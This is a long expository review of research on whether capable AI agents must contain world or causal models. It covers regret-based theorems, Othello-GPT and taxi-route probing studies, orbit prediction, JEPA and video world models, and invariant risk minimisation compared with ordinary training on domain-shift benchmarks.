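The experimenter can find out what affects rain by intervening on other variables. Suppose the experimenter fixes the air pressure at a high level and the agent switches at q = 4/9. The formula then gives a 10% chance of rain. When the pressure is fixed at a low level, the agent bets on rain from the start, so the experimenter forces dry weather instead. The agent switches when the probability of forced dry weather reaches 1/6, which implies a 60% chance of rain. Pressure therefore affects rain. But if the experimenter pushes down the barometer's needle and leaves the pressure alone, the agent still switches at 2/7, so the needle doesn't affect rain. An agent that mistook the needle for a cause would switch at the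 wrong point and lose bets it could have won.

An agent with a little regret may switch slightly early or late, which makes the estimates less exact. Richens and Everitt prove that the error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. The reconstruction may miss weak causal links, but it does not add false ones. They also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions under these shifts for any goal that depends on the same variables.

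They tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated problems with two hidden variables. Even when the agent's regret was allowed to reach 30% of the difference in value between its two options, the method identified the causal structure in about 90% of the problems. The agent was a program that calculated the best decision and sometimes departed from it within the permitted regret. The test therefore supports the extraction method, but gives no evidence that trained networks have low enough regret for the theorem to apply.

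### What the theorem assumes

The result depends on these assumptions:

- The agent has low regret under all local interventions on the environment's variables, including variables it cannot observe, and under random mixtures of such interventions. A local intervention fixes, shifts or flips a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred.
- The agent's decision does not change the parts of the environment that determine its payoff. A weather forecaster satisfies this, but a doctor whose treatment alters the course of a disease does not.
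- The best decision depends on the environment's probabilities, so no single rule is best everywhere.
- The variables have finitely many values and include all common causes. Whoever extracts the model also knows what the variables are and how the payoff depends on them.
- The environment is not one of the extremely rare exceptions, such as one where a variable changes the spread of possible payoffs but never their average.

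The theorem assumes that the agent knows about the shift. This assumption makes the theorem apply more widely, because an agent that copes with a shift without knowing about it would also cope if it knew.

The theorem assumes that no single rule is best everywhere, so it does not apply to the digit-copying network of 1998. Copying the input is correct whatever mixture of even and odd numbers that network receives, which is why it did not need a causal model.

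Low regret under all local interventions is the most demanding assumption, and probably no system in use satisfies it. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would reveal only part of the causal model. The theorem also does not cover some shifts, such as those that add new variables or change which cases enter the data.

The theorem implies that more data of the same kind may not be enough to cure brittleness. The hospital's records fit two causal stories, and treating everybody is right in one and wrong in the other, so a learner with only these records and no further assumptions cannot be sure of choosing well. Richens and Everitt point out that adapting a network to new conditions likewise involves a hidden problem of finding out what causes what. If the training data and assumptions do not determine the causal structure, no learning algorithm can guarantee low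 regret under all these shifts.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour could arise without an internal model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) challenges this view with a theorem about agents that pursue many goals in one environment.

Some researchers look for a world model inside a network by altering the part that seems to represent the world and checking that the network's behaviour changes to match. In a footnote to their paper, Richens and colleagues object that this is circular, because it amounts to assuming low regret under interventions, which by the 2024 theorem nearly assumes a causal world model. A critic could make a similar complaint about the theorem itself, since low regret under interventions is also its premise. The proof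 would still be valid, because its purpose is to establish that close connection. But the theorem would be of limited use as evidence about a particular machine, since testing the machine under all those interventions is hardly easier than finding its causal model.

The 2025 theorem instead assumes that the agent succeeds at goals, which is easier to observe. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in. The agent can reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions, and the probabilities of moving between states do not change over time. The agent has at least two actions and does not choose between them at random. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent must achieve every such goal at least 1 − δ times as often as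 the best possible agent. A world model here means an estimate of how likely each next state is, given any state and action.

To extract this model, the experimenter again offers bets. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens with some fixed probability. The experimenter offers it two goals for 100 pushes: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The robot's first action commits it to one of them. When r is 0, "more than r" is almost certainly the better choice. As r rises, a competent robot switches to "at most r" near the median number of openings. If it switches at about 30, the door opens about 30% of the time.

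If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, suppose P is 30% and the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. With goals of up to 101 sub-goals, the estimate is within about 7 percentage points of the truth, and with up to 10,001 it is within 0.7 points. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible one, the estimate at 101 sub-goals is still within about 9 points, so even an agent that often fails at long plans needs an accurate model for them.

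Short-sighted agents are an exception. An agent whose goals all end with the next state can act perfectly if it knows which action is most likely to succeed, without knowing how likely success is. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices.

They also trained agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's premise. The extracted models still had a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests the result does not depend on success at every goal, although the environment was tiny.

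Handling new goals requires less causal knowledge than handling new environments. Suppose the state includes both air pressure and the position of a barometer's needle. An agent can plan perfectly if it can predict where both will be after each of its actions, even without knowing that the pressure moves the needle. It would need to know this if somebody glued the needle in place. The 2025 theorem's premise is therefore easier to check, but the theorem establishes less about the agent's grasp of cause and effect.

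### Randomness, hidden states and memory

Later papers have removed several of these restrictions. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended the 2024 theorem to sequences of decisions that change the environment. Most of what robots and doctors do involves such decisions.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the 2025 theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can only partly see. Agents that randomise must still learn about their environment, though an outsider recovers a less accurate model from their choices. The proof for these agents requires δ to be below one half. Cifuentes also shows that the theorem only requires agents to succeed at goals that offer two alternative sequences. The number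 of goals then grows much more slowly with n, and the error shrinks roughly as log(n)/n, faster than the original 1/√n.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires an agent to do well on average over a set of test goals, instead of on every goal. Each test is a bet, and low regret limits how often the agent can take the worse side. For example, if the better side wins 80% of the time and the agent wins at least 95% as often as it would by always taking the better side, it takes the worse side at most about 7% of the time. What each action would do can be approximately recovered from these choices.

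Nayebi proves that they are not generally enough to recover counterfactuals, even from a perfect agent. The two models of the severe patient show why, because they predict the same results for every action but give different answers about what would have happened to somebody who recovered. Answering that question requires a structural causal model, which specifies how the same background factors would have played out under a different action. Environments without randomness are an exception, since the outcome of each action is certain.

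When part of the state is hidden, Nayebi's conclusion is weaker. Different hidden processes can look the same to the agent on every test, so low regret no longer guarantees that anyone can recover the environment's true probabilities. Low regret still implies that the agent's memory must distinguish between histories that call for different predictions, but only when the tests reveal the difference, because no theorem of this type can show that an agent must represent something that makes no difference to its goals.

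Yamin and colleagues consider agents that do not know which environment they are in. Suppose a bend looks the same on a dry day and on a day with invisible ice, but has to be taken at different speeds. A driver who does nearly as well as possible on both days must remember something that distinguishes them, such as an earlier skid. Yamin and colleagues prove that this holds generally when two environments require incompatible actions in the same visible state. If the agent's memory also holds enough information to estimate the value of suitable test goals, an outsider can decode from it roughly what each action would do in the current environment.

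### Learned or built in

None of these theorems implies that engineers must build the model in. The 2024 and 2025 theorems show that anyone who knows an agent's choices could compute a model from them. They do not refer to the network's design or training. An engineer might have written the model down as equations, or training might have produced it in a form spread over millions of weights. Finding out whether training produces such models requires experiments on actual networks.

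The 2024 theorem supports the critics' claim that robustness requires a causal model, at least where its assumptions hold. But it also implies that a network that became robust through training alone would have learned such a model, which is what Bengio hopes for. Richens and Everitt think that training across many environments gives a network an incentive to learn one, but that this incentive is not enough if the training data leave the causal structure undetermined. Some of the missing information could come from experiments by the agent, training in deliberately changed environments, and text that reports experiments.

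The theorems show that an agent that performs well has a model, but they do not show that every brittle system lacks one, since poor performance can have other causes. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent might have an accurate model and still make mistakes when it plans. This resembles the case of the language models that could state the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi but could not carry it out reliably. The 2025 theorem shows that a successful agent's choices contain the information in a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

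Engineers may still have practical reasons to build a model in. Richens and colleagues argue that if a general agent has to learn a world model anyway, designers may as well tackle that problem directly, since explicit models can reduce the training data needed and make an agent easier to inspect. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner that represents a shift as an intervention on a causal model and tracks how likely each possible shift is, along with its estimate of the current state. But somebody has to supply or learn the causal model first. In a hospital or on a busy street, hidden common causes, limited data and the number of variables make this difficult. If the 2025 theorem carries over to such places, training a network to handle long and varied tasks there would be at least as hard.

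## Whether trained networks form models of the world on their own

The theorems on general agents imply that a sufficiently successful agent must have learned a world model, which predicts how its environment changes. They do not show whether any actual network has learned one. To find out, researchers examine what networks compute internally, or give them tests that a network without a world model should fail.

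### Reading a network's activations and changing them

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can check whether the activations encode a particular fact, such as whether a square on a game board is occupied, by training a probe. A probe is a small, separate classifier that predicts the fact from the activations. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations, while a nonlinear probe is itself a small network.

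An accurate probe is weak evidence on its own. It may work out the answer itself from raw traces of the input, so researchers compare it with a probe trained on a network with random weights. The network may also contain the fact without using it. To test for this, researchers change the activations x in small steps until the probe reports a different fact:

x' = x − α · ∂L/∂x

Here L is the probe's error, measured against the fact the researchers want it to report, and α is the size of each step. They then run the rest of the network and check whether its output fits the new fact. If the change had only fooled the probe, as an adversarial example fools an image classifier, we would not expect the output to change to fit that fact.

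### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A new disc flips any opposing discs that lie in a line between it and another disc of its own colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves. It saw only lists of moves, with each move written as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, and was told nothing about the rules or the board.

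After training on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time in new games. Li and colleagues also trained a version on data that left out every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was only 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised games.

A nonlinear probe on the network's seventh layer misclassified squares as black, white or empty 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for a network with random weights. Li and colleagues then edited the activations to change one square at a time and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. For boards that can occur in real games, the predictions had an average of 0.12 wrong or missing moves, down from 2.68 without the edit. For boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.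 The training data could not have contained those boards, so this is good evidence that the network uses its representation of the board to choose moves.

Linear probes did much worse, misjudging at least 20% of squares. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues found that this was because the probes had been trained on the wrong categories. The network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc switches category every turn, so no linear probe with fixed weights can pick out "black". Linear probes work well when trained to distinguish "mine" from "yours". A probe may therefore fail only because researchers guessed the wrong description of the state.

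In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and reported that all of them learned the board layout, with similar internal features. This makes it less likely that the original result was a quirk of one network.

These experiments do not show how the network computes the state of the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post by researchers who tried to reverse-engineer the network, presents evidence that it uses many independent rules, each for a small part of the board. Such a rule might mark the disc on B4 as flipped whenever a player has just moved on A4 and B4 and C4 are occupied. This is often right, but not if that player has no disc further along the line. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact procedure.

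A commenter on the post thought a collection of rules might be close to the best possible solution for a network of this design. Othello-GPT has eight layers and cannot run a loop over the board, so it may need separate copies of even a general rule for different squares. A collection of rules can therefore produce an accurate representation of the board that the network uses, though one would expect errors in positions the rules don't cover.

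### Taxi routes and an impossible map

The usual behavioural test for a world model is whether the network's next step is legal, but this test can be far too easy. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

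They proposed two stricter tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states and a continuation is legal from only one, the network should allow it only from that state. Both tests use continuations several moves long, because different states often have the same legal next moves.

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to networks trained on routes through Manhattan, based on the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each route listed a starting point, a destination and directions such as "north" or "east". The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under varying traffic, and a third from random walks. On new trips, 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

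| Training routes | Legal next turns | Same place, same continuations (1 = perfect) | Different places told apart (1 = perfect) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, detours at half of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 0% |
| Shortest in varying traffic | Nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 0% |
| Random | Nearly 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 97% |

To test detours, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. The shortest-route network's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69% when each turn had a 1% chance of a detour, and to 8% when the chance was 10%. A program with a street map would plan a new route from wherever it ended up.

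The researchers also reconstructed the map that best fitted each network's routes. Even the map from the random-route network included streets that pointed in impossible directions and nonexistent flyovers. When the researchers added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network made them, the reconstructed map stayed much closer to the real one, so occasional errors could not explain the network's false map.

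But this network also coped best with detours. It still produced valid routes 74% of the time when three turns in four were detours. A map can therefore be badly wrong in places and still support fairly robust behaviour. The random-route network was larger than the shortest-route one and had about 39 times as much training data, but these differences alone do not explain its advantage. The varying-traffic network was just as large and had 14 times as much data as the shortest-route one, yet it coped slightly worse with detours. The most likely explanation is that random routes include the kinds of odd positions that detours lead to.

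Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games passed both stricter tests and handled forced moves almost perfectly, while a version trained on far fewer championship games failed. Championship games also cover a narrower range of positions than random ones.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Johannes Kepler described the shape of planetary orbits accurately in the 17th century, but his laws did not cover other kinds of motion. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies and r is the distance between them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained on orbits would learn Newton's force law.

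Researchers trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences of planetary positions from simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.) The researchers then fine-tuned the network, or trained it further on a small number of new examples, to predict the force on each planet. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits, and it predicted the rest poorly. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities did well.

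In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. It recovered Newton's law from the simple method's predictions. From the network's predictions it produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and one of these, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), did not include distance. These results show that no simple law described the network's predictions across the samples. They don't show that the network contained five laws, because symbolic regression will return some formula for almost any numbers.

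The researchers also fine-tuned networks on small invented tasks in which the answer depended only on the state of an Othello board. Five types of network that had learned to predict Othello moves were all worse at telling different boards apart on these tasks than untrained copies were. They tended to give similar answers for boards that had the same legal next moves. Training on legal moves had rewarded this, and had not rewarded distinguishing such boards further. This is compatible with the earlier probes, because the board can be present in a network's activations and affect its moves even if the network doesn't rely on it when learning something new.

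Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the problem with orbits to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it did so only roughly. A probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. A network that represents positions this badly cannot accurately compute distances or a force that depends on them.

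Liu and colleagues instead gave networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to them during training, so that small errors would not build up. The networks then learned one of two approaches, depending on how many past positions they saw:

| Past positions visible | R² for the dimensions of the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | About 0.9 |
| 2 | About 0.9 | 0.999 |

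With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler would. Two positions are too few for this, but they give the planet's location and velocity, which are enough to predict the next position with Newton's law. If something pushed the planet, a network that fits one ellipse to points from before and after the push would go wrong, while one that computes the force would be right again once both its positions came from after the push. Liu and colleagues expect such an advantage but did not test it.

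Networks given more positions predicted ordinary orbits more accurately, so training for accuracy alone would favour Kepler's approach. The researchers had to impose the two-position limit, which builds in some knowledge of physics, though far less than writing in Newton's law would. They also made the task easier by giving every sun the same mass. Their evidence comes from probes, so it does not show that the networks used the force to make their predictions.

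### Intermediate steps in larger models

Most of these networks are small and learned a single task. The best-known evidence from a commercial language model comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model could answer from a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, or first work out that Dallas is in Texas.

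The researchers approximated the model with a second network, which is easier to interpret because only a few of its units are active at once. They found activations that represent Texas between those for Dallas and Austin. When they replaced the Texas activations in the original model with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model therefore did use the intermediate step, though it also had a more direct link from Dallas to Austin. A single answer can come partly from reasoning and partly from a memorised association.

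The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A chain of two facts is also much less than a world model, because it does not predict how anything changes.

Looking ahead in a game comes closer to having a model of the world. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, found that the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, internally represents the best future moves in certain positions, and that its choice of the current move depends heavily on them. Nobody had programmed this into the network, but chess has fixed rules and Leela is not a language model.

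### LeCun's proposal

Yann LeCun thinks language models are the wrong starting point. In 2022 he proposed a machine built around a world model that fills in missing information about the present and predicts the results of imagined actions. He wants it to make these predictions in a learned representation space, so that it would not have to predict every pixel of a video.

Suppose a ball covering 100 pixels rolls past a tree whose leaves cover 10,000, and each leaf pixel flickers at random between 0 and 1. The best a network can do for a leaf pixel is to predict 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25, or 2,500 for the whole tree. If the network puts the ball in the wrong place, it gets another 200 pixels wrong. Learning exactly how the ball moves would therefore reduce the total error only from 2,700 to 2,500. (The numbers are invented.)

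LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) has an encoder that compresses each scene into a list of numbers, called a code. A predictor takes the code for the present scene, and possibly an action, and predicts the code for the future scene. The training error is the distance between the predicted code and the actual one, so the encoder can leave out details that are hard to predict, such as the movement of leaves. But the encoder could also reduce the error to zero by giving every scene the same code, so developers need extra training rules to prevent this.

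The encoder might also discard something useful. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, agrees that a world model should not aim to reproduce every pixel, but argues that trying to reconstruct a scene is a good way to learn what the representation has lost. The Othello networks that merged boards with the same legal moves illustrate the danger, since the differences between those boards mattered for later tasks, though not for training.

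*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta's V-JEPA 2 as an example of pretraining on video that can support robot planning. It also cites the founding of AMI, LeCun's company, as a sign of growing investment in world models. Neither example yet shows that the approach leads to more general reasoning than predicting text or pixels does.

### Video and agent models in 2026

Developers use the term "world model" for very different systems. OpenAI's Sora generates video from a description, Google DeepMind's Genie generates environments that a user can act in, and Nvidia's Cosmos produces simulations for training robots. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes passive models, which learn what usually comes next, from action-conditioned models, which predict how an environment responds to an action.

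A passive model can be realistic and still mislead an agent. In videos of city streets, umbrellas and rain appear together, much like the barometer's needle and storms, so an agent that used such a model to choose actions might conclude that opening umbrellas brings rain. The Shanghai team argues more generally that a video generator can produce realistic futures and still be unreliable for control if it gets hidden states or the effects of interventions wrong.

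*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, applies the action-conditioned approach to software. The model reads what an agent has done so far and its next action, then predicts what the computer will return, such as the error message when a script runs out of memory. It learned from more than 10 million records of interactions in seven settings, including web searches, command lines and Android apps. Yang proposed this kind of simulator for tasks in which real trials are slow or expensive.

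Such records avoid part of the problem with the hospital's records. Doctors may treat patients because of something the records leave out, but a software agent chooses its action from the text it has received. If the world model sees all of that text, no hidden feature of the computer can have influenced both the action and the result. The training data also includes recordings of people at a command line, which can still have this problem because a person may know things the recording does not show.

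The Qwen team reports, based on its own results, that its model predicts responses better than leading models and that agents trained partly in its simulations can outperform agents trained only in real environments. Comparing the predictions with real responses properly tests the predicted effects, but graders score the predictions on several qualities, so the model could have a high average score and still get important details wrong.

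*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models need an explicit record of the state. In a new game with written rules, the paper's agents won about 79% of the time and language models 11%. But the agents had practised in a simulator that showed them the exact state, while the language models worked from text, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap came from practice or from seeing the exact state.

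### Continuation, intervention and coherence

In a study, "intervention" may mean a change to the environment or a change inside the network. Only a change to the environment directly tests whether the network can predict the effects of actions.

| Result | What the researchers changed | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Othello moves, legal turns, orbit positions | Nothing | Realistic continuation |
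| Replaced squares in Othello-GPT, Texas replaced by California | The network's activations | Whether the network uses a representation |
| Force predictions after fine-tuning | The task | Whether earlier learning carries over |
| Taxi detours | The route | Behaviour after an intervention |
| *Qwen-AgentWorld*'s predicted responses | The agent's action | Prediction under intervention |
| Realism of generated video | Nothing | Realistic continuation |

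No single result of this kind can show whether a network has a coherent model or a patchwork of heuristics, because a large enough patchwork can pass any test its rules happen to cover. The Manhattan map has about 21 million combinations of location and destination, so separate rules for familiar routes are unlikely to be enough to pass a test that samples these combinations widely and adds detours. Othello-GPT's success on impossible boards is strong evidence of a coherent model for the same reason.

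Another test is to change one fact and check everything that depends on it. If the activations for Texas belong to a coherent representation of American geography, replacing them with California's should change the answers about the capital, the largest city, the neighbouring states and the nearest ocean. If the network has only a patchwork of separate facts, some answers would change and others would still be about Texas.

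Researchers can also compare how errors are distributed. A coherent but slightly inaccurate map would put a street in the same wrong place whatever route led there, while a patchwork would put it in different places depending on the route. The network trained on random taxi routes falls somewhere between the two. It could tell different places apart almost perfectly, but about half the time it did not treat two routes to the same place as equivalent.

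## Training networks to find causal structure

The Othello and taxi-route networks were trained to continue sequences, and they learned whatever helped them do that. Other researchers have tried to train networks explicitly to find causes by changing the objective, the data or both.

### Comparing two countries

A cause predicts its effect equally well wherever the mechanism between them stays the same, but a shortcut's reliability depends on local circumstances. In the cow and camel example, the animal's shape gave the right answer in 80% of photographs everywhere, and the background did so in 95% of the training photographs. Suppose the developers add an equally large set from a second country, where the background is right only 85% of the time. (These numbers are also invented.)

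If they mix the two sets, the background predicts the correct label 90% of the time, so a network trained in the ordinary way still relies on it more than on shape. Keeping the sets separate lets the learner detect that the background's accuracy differs by ten points between the countries while the shape's accuracy stays the same. The background is therefore the likely shortcut, even though it is the more accurate cue in both countries and none of the photos show a cow on a beach.

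The comparison needs enough data. With 1,000 photographs per country, the difference has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a gap of ten points is very unlikely to be chance. With 50 per country, the standard error is about six points, and the same gap could well be chance. Researchers were still studying this problem in June 2026 (*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*). Shape also has to be equally accurate in both countries. If the second country's photographs were darker, shape would be less reliable there too, and the learner would have no stable cue to find.

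### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned this comparison into a training objective. They divide the network into a representation Φ, which turns a photograph into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a probability of "cow". Training looks for the Φ and w that minimise

Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), provided that w is the best classifier for Φ in every environment e

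where Rᵉ is the average error in environment e (here, a country). If Φ keeps only the background, the best probability to attach to grass is 95% in the first country and 85% in the second, so no single w is best in both. If Φ keeps only the shape, the best probability is 80% in both. The method works only because the network gives probabilities. A classifier that could only answer "cow" or "camel" from the background would do best with "grass means cow" in both countries.

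Enforcing the condition exactly would mean finding the best classifier for each environment again whenever Φ changed. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace it with a penalty:

Σₑ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · Σₑ (dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²

Here Φ is the whole network and w is a single number that scales its confidence up or down. The derivative measures how the error in one environment would change if the network became slightly more confident. Suppose a network relies on the background and always gives its answer a probability of 90%. It is underconfident in the first country, where the derivative is −0.11, and overconfident in the second, where it is +0.11. In mixed data these derivatives cancel out, so ordinary training does not correct either one. If each is squared first, they add up to 0.024. A network that relies on shape and always gives its answer a probability of 80% has a derivative of zero in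 both countries.

λ sets how much the penalty counts. On the usual logarithmic measure of error, the background network's errors in the two countries add up to 0.65 and the shape network's to 1.00, so the background network does better when λ is zero. When λ is above about 15, the penalty outweighs this advantage and the shape network does better.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on coloured pictures of handwritten digits. The network had to distinguish 0–4 from 5–9, but the researchers had flipped a quarter of the labels, so the digit's shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time. The colour matched the label in 80% of the pictures in one training set and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test pictures. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training sets and 17.1% on the test. Invariant risk minimisation reached 70.8% and 66.9%, close to the 73.0% test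 accuracy of a network trained without colour. It made the network rely much less on colour, although the researchers had not identified colour as the shortcut during training.

Invariance is linked to causation because a predictor must rely on the outcome's direct causes to stay invariant under all interventions that leave the outcome's own mechanism unchanged. In a labelled photograph, the cow's shape is a cause of the label "cow", because a person looked at the picture and then wrote the label. Arjovsky and colleagues expect ordinary training to do well on such labels, because people label pictures in much the same way everywhere. They expect invariance to help more when the label doesn't come from someone looking at the picture, as when a network has to predict a biopsy result from an X-ray.

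### How a shortcut can pass the test

The objective can fail even with unlimited data from each environment. Suppose that cows usually stand near fences and camels do not, and that the fence cue is right 85% of the time in the first country and 95% in the second. Each of the two misleading cues would give itself away, since its accuracy varies. But a network can count how many of them point to a cow:

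| What the network uses | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 80% | 80% |
| Background | 95% | 85% |
| Fence | 85% | 95% |
| Number of cues that point to a cow | 90% | 90% |

If the cues err independently, then in either country an animal is a cow 99% of the time when both cues point to a cow and half the time when only one does. The number of cues pointing to a cow therefore incurs no penalty as a predictor, and it beats shape by ten points. But it fails on a beach without fences. A third country where both cues were right 85% of the time would reveal this flaw.

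In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) prove a general version of this for data that are a linear mixture of stable and varying features. If there are more environments than varying features, the objective picks out the stable features. Otherwise, the best solution under the objective relies on some of the varying ones. Photographs probably contain far more varying features than there are environments to train on. Arjovsky and colleagues had already acknowledged that their guarantee required many environments, though two were enough in the digit experiment.

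For non-linear data, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a network that uses only stable features on nearly all inputs that resemble the training data and behaves like an ordinarily trained network almost everywhere else. Its penalty is so small that detecting the problem could take a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of varying features. On data where the shortcuts reverse, the network is almost always wrong. The proof shows that the objective cannot rule out such a network, although training might not produce it in practice. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training environments covered the possible conditions well enough to prevent this, ordinary training would do about as well. Several later variants of the method have the same problems.

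### Tests against ordinary training

Two of the method's four inventors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), then compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They used seven collections of images, each divided into domains such as photographs and cartoons. They left out one domain at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the one left out, training 45,900 networks in all. The table includes CORAL, the method with the highest average score, which makes the features' averages and correlations match across domains.

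| Method | Average of seven collections | Camera traps | Coloured digits | Coloured digits, settings chosen on the hidden domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 47.2% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 66.0% | 47.9% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 46.4% | 51.7% | 57.6% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Invariance hardly helped on the camera-trap pictures, which come from the collection by Beery and colleagues. (The digit scores are averages over three hidden domains, so they are not comparable with the earlier 66.9%.)

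The last two columns suggest why invariant risk minimisation lost its advantage on the digits. Developers usually choose λ by comparing accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, but there the background network scores 90% and the shape network 80%, so this selects a λ that keeps the shortcut. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed each method 20 trials on data from the hidden domain, invariant risk minimisation beat ordinary training by almost 12 points. The method can remove a shortcut, but to confirm that it has, a developer may need examples where the shortcut fails.

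Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also did their ordinary training unusually well, using a larger network than most earlier studies, tuning it carefully and varying the training pictures with random crops and colour changes. It outperformed the published results of specialised methods, some of which might have improved with the same treatment. They also doubt that some of the collections are realistic, since somebody who wanted to classify cartoons would label a few cartoons. They suggest comparing hospitals or cities instead.

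Later results were mixed. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that most methods also did about as well as ordinary training on WILDS, a benchmark of real-world data shifts, such as those between hospitals. The paper's own causally motivated method did better than ordinary training on almost all the datasets tested.

Averages may also hide the benefit. A network that scores 95%, 90%, 85% and 50% in four domains has the same average as one that scores 80% in all of them, but a user in the fourth domain would much prefer the second network. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) makes this argument for its own causal method, which was only competitive on average but had the best accuracy in the worst domain. The paper calls for more datasets that show methods' worst-case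 performance.

### When researchers choose the causes themselves

Researchers can often identify the causes of an outcome in a table of medical or employment records, but not in a photograph. Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt did this for 16 prediction tasks in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (2024), training some predictors only on features judged to be causes and others on every feature. The predictors trained on every feature were more accurate in both new and familiar domains.

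This can happen even if the causal theory is correct, because the theory guarantees the best performance under the worst possible shift, and most real shifts are milder. In a third country where the background was right 85% of the time, the background network would still be five points more accurate than the shape network. The shape network does better only where the background is right less than 80% of the time.

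A list of causes may also be incomplete. In the hospital example, treatment affects recovery, but a network given only the treatment would be wrong by 12 points at a hospital that treated patients at random, because it has no information about severity. A fever reading could partly stand in for severity, even if fever had no effect on recovery. A predictor with many non-causal features can therefore be more stable than one with only a few causes.

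Defenders of causal methods can reply that the 16 tasks may not have included severe shifts, and that prediction is only one use of causal knowledge. A hospital choosing a treatment, for example, needs to know the treatment's effect, however well other features predict recovery. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023), which reuses Nastl and Hardt's lists of causes, cites earlier evidence that relying only on causes lowers accuracy, and calls this a trade-off between understanding and predicting. These replies are reasonable, but they weaken the case for causal features as a general solution to brittleness, because a developer would have to expect a severe shift before accepting lower accuracy in other conditions.

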